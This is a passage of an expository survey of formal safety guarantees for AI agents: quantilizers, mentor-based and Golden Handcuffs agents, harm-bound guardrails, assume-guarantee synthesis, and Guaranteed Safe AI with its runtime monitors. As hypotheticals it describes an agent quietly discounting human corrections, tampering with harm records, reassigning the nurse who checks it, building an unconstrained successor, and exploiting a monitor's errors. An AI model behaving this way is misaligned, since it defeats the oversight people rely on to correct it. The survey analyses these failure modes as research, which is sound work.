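A real agent would have to learn its utilities from data and would not always find the best plan. Nayebi bounds the effect of both errors. Let m be the error in the learned utility and c the value lost through imperfect planning. In a single round, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or has too much impact is at most C(c + 4m), where C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is about 2.3, so if c + 4m is 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 2.3%.

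The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is a kind of average, but the theorem requires m to bound the largest error over all possible histories. A learned utility could be almost exact in 999,999 histories out of a million and badly wrong in the last. Its average error would be tiny, but m would be large and the theorem's bound would be useless. Tests on familiar data can estimate the average error but can miss the largest one, which may occur in a situation nobody has thought of.

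Nayebi's result for many rounds, proved in an appendix, is much weaker. It uses a discount factor γ, so a reward one round later counts only γ times as much. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. The margin for low impact is at most the fourth weight, and the first four weights add up to more than four times the fourth. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) to be below 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Nayebi gives a limit of up to 1/3 but overlooks that raising the fourth weight eventually forces up the three above it. At γ = 1/9, an agent would value a benefit two rounds away at about 1% of its immediate worth. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards.

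The bound on failure also includes the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. For ten rounds and a γ of 1/9, this sum is about 436 million, and a smaller γ makes it larger. The bound grows in proportion to the errors, as Nayebi emphasises, but exponentially with the number of rounds. Unless the errors are almost zero, it soon exceeds 100% and no longer limits the probability of failure.

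The long-run guarantee of benefit also applies only if the expected task utility in the worst safe round is at least B, which is the most that any round can yield. Even then, the formula allows no error. The single-round theorem shows what a ranked set of utilities makes an agent do, but the bounds for many rounds don't yet support a claim about a deployed system. The version published in 2026 says that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models.

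### Correction as a relation

An agent may accept every correction and still not learn from it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, consider agents that modify how they learn. In their example, a learner receives both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually reduces the weight it gives the corrections. It still performs well and processes feedback, but each correction changes it less. They call this "structural incorrigibility" because the agent loses the capacity to learn from correction without ever refusing it.

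Their own experiment is only weak evidence that this happens. They trained one small classifier up to a fixed limit and another well beyond it, then gave both the same corrective training. Accuracy on new correction data rose by 0.0050 for the classifier that stopped at the limit and 0.0044 for the other, but the spread in each figure is more than five times the difference between them. The research they cite on "loss of plasticity" is better evidence, because it found that deep neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn from new experience.

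Wang and colleagues call the capacity to go on learning from correction "teachability", and describe it as a relation between a learner, a teacher and an environment that supplies corrective signals. The off-switch game also suggests that deference depends on more than the agent, since the same robot waits for a human who errs 5% of the time and ignores one who errs 20% of the time. Similarly, a pump controller that obeys every command can be corrected on a ward where a nurse reads the alarms, but not in a bedroom where the patient is asleep.

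Their definition of teachability covers only a specified "deployment envelope", which corresponds to M, the environment class. Within it, the agent must remain teachable after any change to itself that its controls permit. They propose a gate that rejects changes that would make the agent less teachable, but acknowledge that the gate is useless if the agent can rewrite it. The gate therefore needs outside protection, such as separate hardware or human approval, and a proof that it works must include assumptions about that protection. *Corrigibility Transformation* instead converts nearly any goal into one that accepts changes requested through designated channels. Such a goal keeps those channels open, but whether the changes are improvements depends on who controls the channels and what they know.

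People must also correct the agent in time. In the off-switch game, the human decides whether to switch the robot off before it acts, and she already knows what the action is worth. In an unfamiliar environment, she may find out only by seeing the result. If the result is a trap, switching the agent off afterwards doesn't undo it.

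## Theorems that cover unknown environments with outside help

Several researchers have proved theorems about very broad classes of environments, in some cases all environments, by giving the agent outside help. Their agents copy or consult someone whose behaviour is already safe, or rely on partial models of the world or records of past harm. A person may know from long practice how to avoid a danger they can't foresee. For example, a nurse who has given a drug safely for twenty years doesn't need to list everything that would go wrong if she gave it differently.

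### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed one of the simplest designs, the "quantilizer". MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market. If it maximises profit and ignores everything else, it may cause a market crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades that competent people make. It ranks these by expected profit, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability in the trusted distribution.

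Let b(a) be the trusted probability of action a. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it must divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It therefore takes action a with a probability Q(a) of at most b(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the expected cost of action a in the real environment, which nobody needs to know. If costs are never negative, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ b(a)c(a).

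The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If q is 0.01 and people's trades have an expected cost of 0.0001, the quantilizer's is at most 0.01.

This holds for any cost function and any environment, because c(a) includes the environment's response. But the trusted distribution's cost depends on the environment. If market conditions change and ordinary trades become a hundred times riskier, the bound rises from 0.01 to 1, which rules nothing out if the cost is the probability of a crash. The guarantee is useful only if the trusted behaviour is already very safe in every environment in M.

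The quantilizer can reach this bound. Suppose one in 10,000 of the trades people make would cause a crash, and these trades also look the most profitable. A maximiser always makes one of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so 1% of the time, a hundred times as often as people do.

The same inequality limits the benefits. If people would make a particular brilliant trade once in a million attempts, the quantilizer makes it at most once in 10,000. It is roughly as good as a person who has a hundred ordinary ideas and picks one of the best, which is useful but far from superhuman.

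The factor also compounds over successive decisions. An agent that quantilizes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If it quantilizes complete ten-step plans instead, the factor is only 10, but it must commit to a plan before seeing how the first steps turn out.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

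*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns from its mentor's answers and from the results of its own actions, whereas a quantilizer learns from neither. The agent may eventually outperform its mentor. Its prior must cover the true environment and can cover every computable one. At each step, the agent considers only the most probable environments, taking enough of them to account for a fraction β of its belief, say 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those environments.

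Pessimism discourages the agent from experimenting, so it sometimes asks the mentor to choose an action. To decide when to ask, it samples an environment and a mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do there. It asks if that value exceeds the worst-case estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

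Their safety theorem uses the same kind of imaginary hell that crippled Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent. Let E be any event that has never happened, such as the release of a toxic gas. The true environment has a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of their probabilities constant. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always considers the twin, and any action that causes E looks worthless to it, so it does something else or asks the mentor.

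The dogmatic agent never discovered that its hell was imaginary. This agent can find out, because its mentor can do something new and show that no hell follows.

The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the twin's prior weight. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep this bound at or below 1%. Nobody has to define E in advance, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise it, as long as the mentor never causes it. But a program must be able to detect E from the record of actions and observations within a certain time, so the theorem doesn't cover harm that leaves no trace in that record.

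The theorem also concerns only who takes the last step. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails 0.5, so the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. An observer is then certain to eventually become 99% sure that the coin is biased, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice.

The safety theorem still applies, so if β is very close to 1, the toss that finally convinces the observer will usually be the mentor's own. If convincing the observer were a catastrophe, the mentor would cause it by doing what it always does, in a situation the agent had created. Trusting a mentor therefore means trusting it in situations it would never have got into by itself.

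### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

An agent that only imitates a person doesn't need a model of the environment. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) give their agent a prior over the policies that a human demonstrator might be following. At each step, the agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the most probable policies gives it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks the demonstrator what to do.

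Suppose two policies are plausible. Under one, the demonstrator turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, while under the other she turns each way half the time. The imitator turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30% of the time, and asks the remaining 20%.

A policy counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable policies, where α is a parameter. If the demonstrator's true policy has prior weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the imitator's probability of choosing an action without asking is no higher than the demonstrator's probability of choosing it, because the imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives that action. When the imitator asks, the demonstrator chooses, so adding the two cases makes an action at most twice as likely as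 it would be if the demonstrator were in charge.

This result's only assumption about how the environment works is that an action's effects don't depend on who chose it. But the imitator is only as safe as the demonstrator, and whether she is safe depends on the environment. The realizability assumption now applies to the demonstrator's policy, which must be in the prior. Cohen and colleagues consider this unrealistic in many settings, since a computational model never matches a person exactly. They also have no general advice on how to estimate w, although α must be well below it.

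The proved bounds are weak over long periods. A factor of two at each of 1,000 steps could multiply the chance of a disaster by about 10³⁰¹. The paper's theorem for long runs has a bound that grows more slowly, but with two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, it improves on repeated doubling only after thousands of trillions of steps.

The imitator did much better than this in a simulation. It replaced a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and it considered about half a million policies. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. The theorem on asking gives an upper bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking. If all the policies start with equal weight, that bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ here, so the proof explains very little of this result.

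### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen simplify the pessimistic agent and make its safety guarantee stronger. The true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. At step t it follows these rules:

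1. If its best policy has an expected value of −1 or less by its own beliefs, a mentor takes this step.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. This lets the agent learn from what the mentor does.
3. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

The agent doesn't need a separate test for novelty. Its prior covers every computable environment and favours those with short programs. Some of them behave normally until a short program that reads the history halts, and then give −L forever. Let p be the agent's probability that such a hell is beginning now. The value it expects is at most

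(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p.

If p is 2/(L + 1) or more, this is −1 or less, so a mentor takes over. In Theorem 5, Ebtekar and Cohen show that a mentor takes over whenever a random program that reads the history has a high enough chance of halting at exactly this point. The chance needed is a constant divided by L + 1, so a larger L makes the agent more cautious.

Corollary 6 applies this to particular events. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise an event E from the history. If L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. A smaller L is therefore enough for events that a shorter program can recognise.

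The proof of this corollary doesn't require the true environment to be in the prior. It shows what the agent will do after any history, so the conclusion holds in every environment, including those that no computer could simulate. The corollary is therefore an output guarantee that follows from the agent's internal properties. It becomes an outcome guarantee only if we also assume that the mentors never cause E and that every serious harm is an event of this kind.

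The agent that chose between two drugs shows why the last premise matters. It prescribed drug A to patients who were much more likely to be allergic than it thought. Doctors had given drug A many times before, so the first wrong prescription would have had a precedent, and the handcuffs would not have prevented it.

### The price of excluding a catastrophe

If the shortest description of a catastrophe is 100 bits long, about the length of 12 characters of plain text, then L must be at least 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times the constant 2^C to exclude it. Each further bit in the description doubles the required L.

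A large L also makes the agent hand over control more often. Theorem 3 limits the expected number of steps at which a mentor takes over for safety to

(L/(1 − γ)) × ln(1/w),

where w is now the prior weight of the true environment. If γ is 0.99 and w is one in a million, this is about 1,400 steps for each unit of L. With L = 1,000, the limit is 1.4 million steps. With L = 2¹⁰⁰, it is about 1.7 × 10³³, which would take more than 50 quadrillion years at a billion steps per second.

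This is only an upper limit, and the true number might be far smaller. But Corollary 6 also implies a lower limit. In its general form, it states that the agent can cause an event for the nth time only if

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L/2^(K+C).

"The agent or a mentor takes an action" is also an event, and a very short program can recognise it. Suppose that program is 10 bits long. If L is large enough to exclude a 100-bit catastrophe, the agent cannot act on its own until n × (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds 2⁹⁰, which takes about 2 × 10²³ steps, or more than six million years at a billion steps per second. Until then, the mentors make every decision, and the agent is safe mainly because it does not act.

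Theorem 1 bounds how far the agent's performance falls short of the best mentor's. If any shortfall at each step is squared, the sum over T steps grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so the average shortfall goes to zero. But the bound includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), and since no squared shortfall can exceed 1, the bound is uninformative until T is greater than 216(L + 1)⁶. This is about 380 million steps for L = 10 and about 10¹⁸³ for L = 2¹⁰⁰.

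Learning from mentors also takes up a lot of time at first. With γ = 0.99, the second rule alone gives mentors control about 70% of the time after a million steps and about 4% of the time after a trillion.

Ebtekar and Cohen note that nobody can compute what their agent would do, because its prior covers all programs, and that a computable version based on earlier work would still be very slow. They also note that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so if a valuable result requires skill that no mentor has, the handcuffs may block it along with the catastrophes.

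The agent might also build a successor that lacks its constraints, which a mentor may be powerless to stop. The designers could use Corollary 6 to prevent this if a short program could recognise unsafe successors. By Rice's theorem, no program can recognise exactly the unsafe ones. The designers could instead apply the corollary to the creation of any new program, but that would also stop the agent from writing useful software that no mentor had written first.

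### A sane advisor

The numbers are less extreme if the agent has only a few possibilities to consider. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts from the n = 2 case of the n-action argument, where one action leads to a trap and the agent can't tell which.

Kosoy lets the agent delegate any decision to a "sane" advisor, who never takes an action that destroys long-term value and takes the best action with at least some small probability. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. The agent takes an action by itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the advisor would sometimes take that action. Otherwise it delegates. With only two actions, it needs to delegate just once, because a sane advisor's choice shows which action is safe.

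Occasional help was not enough in Plaut and colleagues' construction because the mentor's answer in one section of the line gave the agent no information about the other sections. In Kosoy's setting, a single answer can rule out many hypotheses about every state at once.

Kosoy measures the agent's loss relative to the best possible policy for the true environment. If the agent plans 16 times further ahead, the bound on this loss halves, and the bound on the number of delegations only doubles. But the loss bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, it is too loose to be useful unless the agent plans about a trillion steps ahead, even if all the other factors in the formula are 1.

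An advisor who makes one fatal mistake in 10,000 decisions does not meet the definition of sanity, and the agent would treat each action it saw her take as proof that the action is safe. The true combination of environment and advisor must also be on the list.

### Models that describe only part of the world

Kosoy has also worked on weakening realizability itself. She and Diffractor (a pseudonym) set out a theory for this, infra-Bayesianism, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The theory separates ordinary uncertainty, where an agent can assign probabilities, from "Knightian" uncertainty, where it has no basis for assigning them. A hypothesis can then be a range of possible probabilities, and the agent judges each policy by the worst case in that range.

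The agent in the drug example treated an allergy rate from another hospital as exact. If it had instead allowed for any chance of an allergy from 0 to 100% and chosen the drug with the better worst case, it would have prescribed drug B, which was better for its patients. In the worst case, drug A saves 50% of patients and drug B saves 90%. At the hospital where the rate was measured, the same caution would have led to more deaths, because drug A saves 98.6% of such patients there.

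A narrower range makes the agent less cautious, but the guarantee then covers fewer cases. If the agent had allowed only for a chance between 0 and 10%, the worst case for drug A would have been 94.1%, and the agent would have prescribed it. The true chance, 69%, lies outside that range, so the guarantee wouldn't have applied.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, show how an agent can learn which of many such ranges to rely on. For each action, a model specifies a set of possible odds for what happens next. The model counts as true if the real odds always stay within that set, even if they change over time or an opponent chooses them after watching the agent. In one of their examples, a household robot can use fixed odds to describe the movement of objects fairly well, but people's behaviour fits only a set of possible odds and may change in response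 to what the robot has done.

Several models can be true at once, since a vague model and a precise one may both contain the real odds. Appel and Kosoy's agent learns to do about as well as the best worst-case guarantee that any true model gives. Realizability then requires only that at least one model be true, and that model can leave most of the world undescribed. Designers can always meet this requirement by including a model that allows everything, but that model guarantees only the worst case over all environments, which is nearly worthless by the argument about n actions.

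Their bounds become informative after far fewer trials than those for Golden Handcuffs. For a task with 10 states and 4 actions that restarts after each attempt, this takes about 4,000 attempts, ignoring constants and logarithms. But restarting is a strong assumption, because it removes any trap that would outlast an attempt. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves a similar bound for a simpler problem and likewise leaves open when such an algorithm can run efficiently.

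*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes the first working agent of this kind, for small problems in which the state never changes. The agent's worst-case losses were lower than those of standard agents when the environment contained Knightian uncertainty.

The paper also tests the agent on Newcomb's problem, where the reward depends on the agent's policy and not just on its action. An accurate predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box containing $1,000. The agent takes only the closed box, which is the more profitable policy.

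### A limit on the probability of harm

Outside help can also be a guardrail, a separate program that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares its guardrail to a committee whose members have different theories about the world. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. If the correct member is in a minority, the average of the members' forecasts of harm may be much too low. The highest forecast can't be lower than the correct one, so it gives a safe upper limit on the risk.

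Some conceivable theory will always predict disaster, so the guardrail uses only the plausible theories, which it selects with the same kind of rule as the imitator. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest forecast among these theories. This holds even if the kind of data changes over time.

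The choice of α can make a large difference. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and put the chance that an action causes harm at 0.1%, 1% and 60% respectively. The weighted average is about 0.8%. With α = 0.05, the guardrail excludes the third theory and puts the risk at 1%, but with α = 0.005 it includes that theory and puts the risk at 60%. Knowing which α is small enough requires knowing the prior weight of the true theory.

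Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten actions, in which too high a reward causes an explosion and ends the game. There were 1,024 possible rules for the rewards, all equally likely at the start. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the agent often caused an explosion. At values in between, the guardrail sometimes did better and sometimes worse than one that used the average forecast. The true rule was always in the prior, so the guardrail can be far too cautious even when realizability holds.

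Limiting the risk of each action also lets risk accumulate over many actions. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%.

Another difficulty is that the guardrail learns what counts as harm from data. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. If the agent tampers with the records, the second theory fits the data better, and under that theory unrecorded harm does not count. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering itself as harm. Before any tampering occurs, a small enough α keeps both theories in the plausible set, so the guardrail can block the first attempt.

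A practical guardrail would have to estimate these probabilities with a neural network. The agent could then learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this as a problem they have not solved.

### What each guarantee assumes

In all these results, the knowledge of what is safe comes from outside the agent, whether from a person's habits, a designer's models or records of harm.

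| Result | Environment class | What is trusted | What is guaranteed | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Any in which the trusted actions have a low expected cost | A distribution of actions | Expected cost at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution | Conditions in which ordinary actions become risky; many decisions in a row |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Any in the agent's prior, which can include all computable ones | A mentor | The agent probably never causes a detectable event before the mentor does | A true environment outside the prior; a mentor who completes a disaster that the agent has set up |
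| Imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | Any that ignores who chose an action | A demonstrator whose policy is in the prior | Each action is probably never more than twice as likely as under the demonstrator | A policy outside the prior; a demonstrator who is unsafe in this environment; very long runs |
| *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* | Any for safety; computable ones with rewards from 0 to 1 for performance | One or more mentors | The agent never causes a simply described event before a mentor does | Harm that has precedents or needs a long description; unsafe mentors; unsafe successors |
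| Delegative learning (Kosoy) | A finite list of environments with finitely many states | An advisor who never enters a trap | Small long-run loss with few delegations | One fatal mistake by the advisor; a true environment missing from the list |
| Infra-Bayesian learning (Appel and Kosoy) | Any whose odds stay within at least one of the agent's models | The ranges in those models | Average reward close to the best worst case that a true model guarantees | Odds outside every range; traps that the models leave out |
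| Harm bound (Bengio and colleagues) | Any that matches a theory in the prior | The prior and the data about harm | The true risk of an action probably never exceeds the highest plausible forecast | A true theory outside the prior; too large an α; false records; errors in estimating probabilities |

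## Guarantees that rest on an explicit model of the world

Engineers who verify control systems usually write their knowledge of the environment into the theorem, rather than relying on a mentor who may know how to act safely without being able to explain why. They prove "if A, then G", where A describes how the environment behaves and G is what the system guarantees. Computer scientists call this *assume-guarantee reasoning*. The environment class M then contains every environment that satisfies A.

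### Finding the missing assumption

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, asked what designers should assume when no system can meet their specification. Their main example is a simplified hardware design. A controller receives requests and cancellations and can send grants, and it must follow two rules:

1. Every request gets a grant at some later step.
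2. If a cancellation or a grant occurs at one step, the controller does not send a grant at the next.

No controller can follow both rules in every environment. If a cancellation arrives at every step, rule 2 forbids all further grants, so any request goes unanswered.

Designers could assume that cancellations never occur, but a controller built on that assumption would ignore them. A weaker assumption is that each request either arrives without a cancellation or is followed by a step without one. This assumption is too weak, because the controller sends its output at each step before it reads the input. Suppose a request arrives at step 0 without a cancellation. If the controller sends a grant at step 1, the environment can make a second request at step 1, also without a cancellation, and then cancel forever. The second request never gets a grant, because Rule 2 forbids a grant at step 2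 after the one at step 1, and the cancellations rule out all later ones. If the controller waits at step 1, the environment can start cancelling at once, and the first request never gets a grant.

A sufficient assumption is that every request is followed by a *later* step without a cancellation. The controller can then answer every request by sending a grant whenever rule 2 allows one. At the step without a cancellation, it either sends a grant, which answers the request, or sends none, in which case rule 2 allows one at the next step. This assumption differs from the one that fails by a single time step, which a designer could easily overlook.

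There is not always a single weakest assumption. In another of the paper's examples, a system must either keep a signal on until input 1 arrives or keep it off until input 2 arrives. It can succeed if we assume that input 1 will arrive, or if we assume that input 2 will. Assuming only that at least one of them will arrive is not enough, because that doesn't determine whether the signal should be on or off. This is the earlier argument about n actions, with n = 2.

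Chatterjee and colleagues compute an assumption about the environment from the specification alone. They turn the specification into a game on a graph, in which the system and the environment take turns. First, they forbid every environment move after which the two sides could not satisfy the specification even by cooperating. They then add fairness conditions, each requiring the environment to make a certain move infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances to make it.

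The first step is fast relative to the size of the graph. Finding the smallest set of fairness conditions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The algorithm therefore starts with a condition on every environment move and drops conditions one at a time as long as the system can still win. None of the remaining conditions can be dropped, but a different set might be smaller. For the controller with two rules, the algorithm found an assumption weaker than a ban on cancellations, and a second program used that assumption to build a working controller.

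The graph itself can be enormous. Designers often write specifications in temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually", and the time needed to solve such a specification is, in the worst case, doubly exponential in its length. For example, the value of the doubly exponential function 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits when n is 10. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) shows that it can take just as long to decide whether a formula is a legitimate assumption, meaning one that some environment could satisfy whatever the system did.

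Designers with enough computing time can learn what the environment would have to do, but they can't find out whether it will do so without knowing something about whoever sends the cancellations.

### Success by breaking the assumption

A specification of the form "if assumption A holds of the environment, then the system guarantees G" is true whenever A is false. A system that can make A false can therefore meet its specification without achieving G. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows that standard synthesis software produces such systems.

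In their example, two robots share a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows at both ends, so the only way between them is through the middle. The first robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. Its designers don't control the second robot, but they assume it keeps visiting the other two corners, so it will always leave the middle eventually. A sensible first robot would wait for the middle to clear and then cross.

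An existing synthesis tool, slugs, produced a different strategy. Once the second robot has moved to the upper row, the first robot enters the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can no longer reach that corner, which makes the assumption about it false, so the first robot has met its specification. If the second robot doesn't set off at once, the first robot parks in the middle and blocks it.

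Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting only assumptions that the system cannot make false. That would exclude the assumption in the maze, where either robot can block the other. Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption but require that the second robot always remain able to satisfy it. Their algorithm then finds the sensible strategy, and its running time grows no faster with the size of the problem than that of the usual method.

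An agent that manages people or resources has many more ways to make an assumption false. Suppose a hospital's specification is "if a nurse checks the charts every hour, no patient gets the wrong drug", and the agent satisfies it 99% of the time when the nurse does her checks. If the agent assigns her to another ward, the condition is never met, so the specification is satisfied 100% of the time. An agent that can reassign her and maximises the chance of satisfying the specification will therefore do so.

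Requiring that the nurse *could* still do her checks would prevent this, but the agent might still give her so much other work that she rarely does them. The designers would need to specify how likely she must be to do the checks, and their model would have to include everything the agent does that affects her.

An agent can also make an assumption false without benefiting from doing so. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A million safe test miles would then be weak evidence that the next million would be safe, even if the cars' software had not changed.

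### Agents in each other's environment

Each agent's environment includes the other agents. Suppose a patient can safely receive up to 8 units of a painkiller per hour, and two pumps can each deliver up to 5. Each pump's makers have proved that the hourly dose stays within 8 units if the patient gets the drug from no other source. Both theorems are true, but if a hospital connects both pumps, the patient may receive 10 units an hour because each pump makes the other's assumption false. An inspector who examined the pumps separately would find no fault, since each works as designed.

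The makers could instead agree that each pump will deliver at most 4 units. Their guarantees can depend on each other. Suppose each pump keeps to its limit in any hour as long as the other has done so in all earlier hours. There are no hours before the first, so both pumps keep to their limits in that hour, and therefore in the second hour and every hour after that.

This kind of mutual dependence doesn't work for promises to do something eventually. If each of two agents promises to send its report once the other's has arrived, both can keep their promises forever without sending anything. The same could happen in the maze if slugs had designed both robots. Each could park in a corner that the other has to visit. Each would then have met its specification because the other had stopped moving.

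Dalrymple and colleagues favour dividing a large system into components with explicit contracts between them, so that engineers can verify each component separately and combine the proofs. This would catch the error with the pumps if the contracts included the total dose. They also note that two redundant components, each with a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, fail together at most one time in a million if their failures are independent. Two agents that rely on the same world model don't fail independently, because an error in the model can make both fail at once.

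### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Bengio, Russell and 15 others, argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that an AI system is safe, as the makers of aircraft and medical devices do. It proposes combining a world model and a safety specification with a *verifier*, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification in the model. Without the world model, engineers could prove guarantees only about the system's outputs.

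"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it. At Level 0, the assumptions are only implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and Level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited. At Level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds. By the argument about n actions, Level 5 can work for a cap on a pump's output but not for a useful limit on harm.

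People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. Suppose a self-driving car needs 2.5 seconds to get through a crossing, and its world model lets pedestrians move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The car can go if nobody is within 5 metres of its path. The proof still holds if a pedestrian changes direction, but not if she runs at 4 metres per second. Designers could allow for sprinters, at 10 metres per second, but the car would then have to wait until nobody was within 25 metres of its path, and on a busy street it might never move.

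A guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 1,000, this bound is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. The value of ε has to come from experience with the model, not from the verifier.

Another of the paper's ideas is to require the system to stay in conditions where its model is known to be accurate. A proof based on present-day physics, for example, could include the requirement that the system never creates conditions in which physicists' theories are untested. This reverses what happened in the maze, because the agent now has to keep A true. The requirement protects well against unknown physics at extreme energies, say, but it gives no protection against an undiscovered effect in conditions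 that physicists believe they understand.

### Monitors and safe modes

Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that check during operation whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup controller takes over. It is designed to achieve less than the main system, and its guarantee depends on weaker assumptions about the environment.

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, describes such an arrangement in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. An advanced controller runs the system, but nobody has to prove that this controller is safe. The verifier checks only that the backup could still recover the situation after the advanced controller's next steps.

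For example, a car might be 40 metres from a wall and approaching it at 20 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. In each half-second step before braking, it travels 10 metres. After one step it will be 30 metres from the wall and still able to stop, but after two it will be 20 metres away and too close to stop. The backup therefore takes over after the first step and stops the car with 5 metres to spare.

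This partly answers the objection that guarantees will hold only for short periods, since checking the next two steps can protect the car for a whole journey. But the model must be right about which situations the car can recover from. On ice, the same car might slow by only 2 metres per second every second and need 100 metres to stop. The monitor might not detect the ice until the car brakes, 30 metres from the wall. A fallback therefore needs a safe mode that works in the actual environment and a monitor that raises the alarm early enough to use it.

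### The dispute over world models

The objection about short periods comes from Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of the two critiques Ammann considers most substantial. Dickson argues that any proofs will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but a defective transistor still could have, and they had proved nothing about the landing itself.

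Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. This is a good answer to the complaint about simplification, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know that the temperature will stay below 50, which is the hard part in an unfamiliar environment.

Ammann gives a similar answer to Dickson's argument that a proof would need detailed data about the initial state of the world. A range of possible starting points is often enough, provided that small uncertainties stay small. In a chaotic system they grow. If an uncertainty starts at a millionth of the possible range and doubles every day, it will cover the whole range in 20 days, and the model will no longer exclude anything. She accepts this limit and recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand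 well and that chaos does not dominate.

Dickson also thinks that supporters of the approach mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and rough estimates, because a proof can establish that the chance of some failure is at most 1%. The original paper's definition supports her, since it allows bounds on probability. It also allows estimates that are sure to become correct only as computing time increases without limit. Such estimates are much less useful to someone who has to decide today, because nobody knows how far off the present estimate is.

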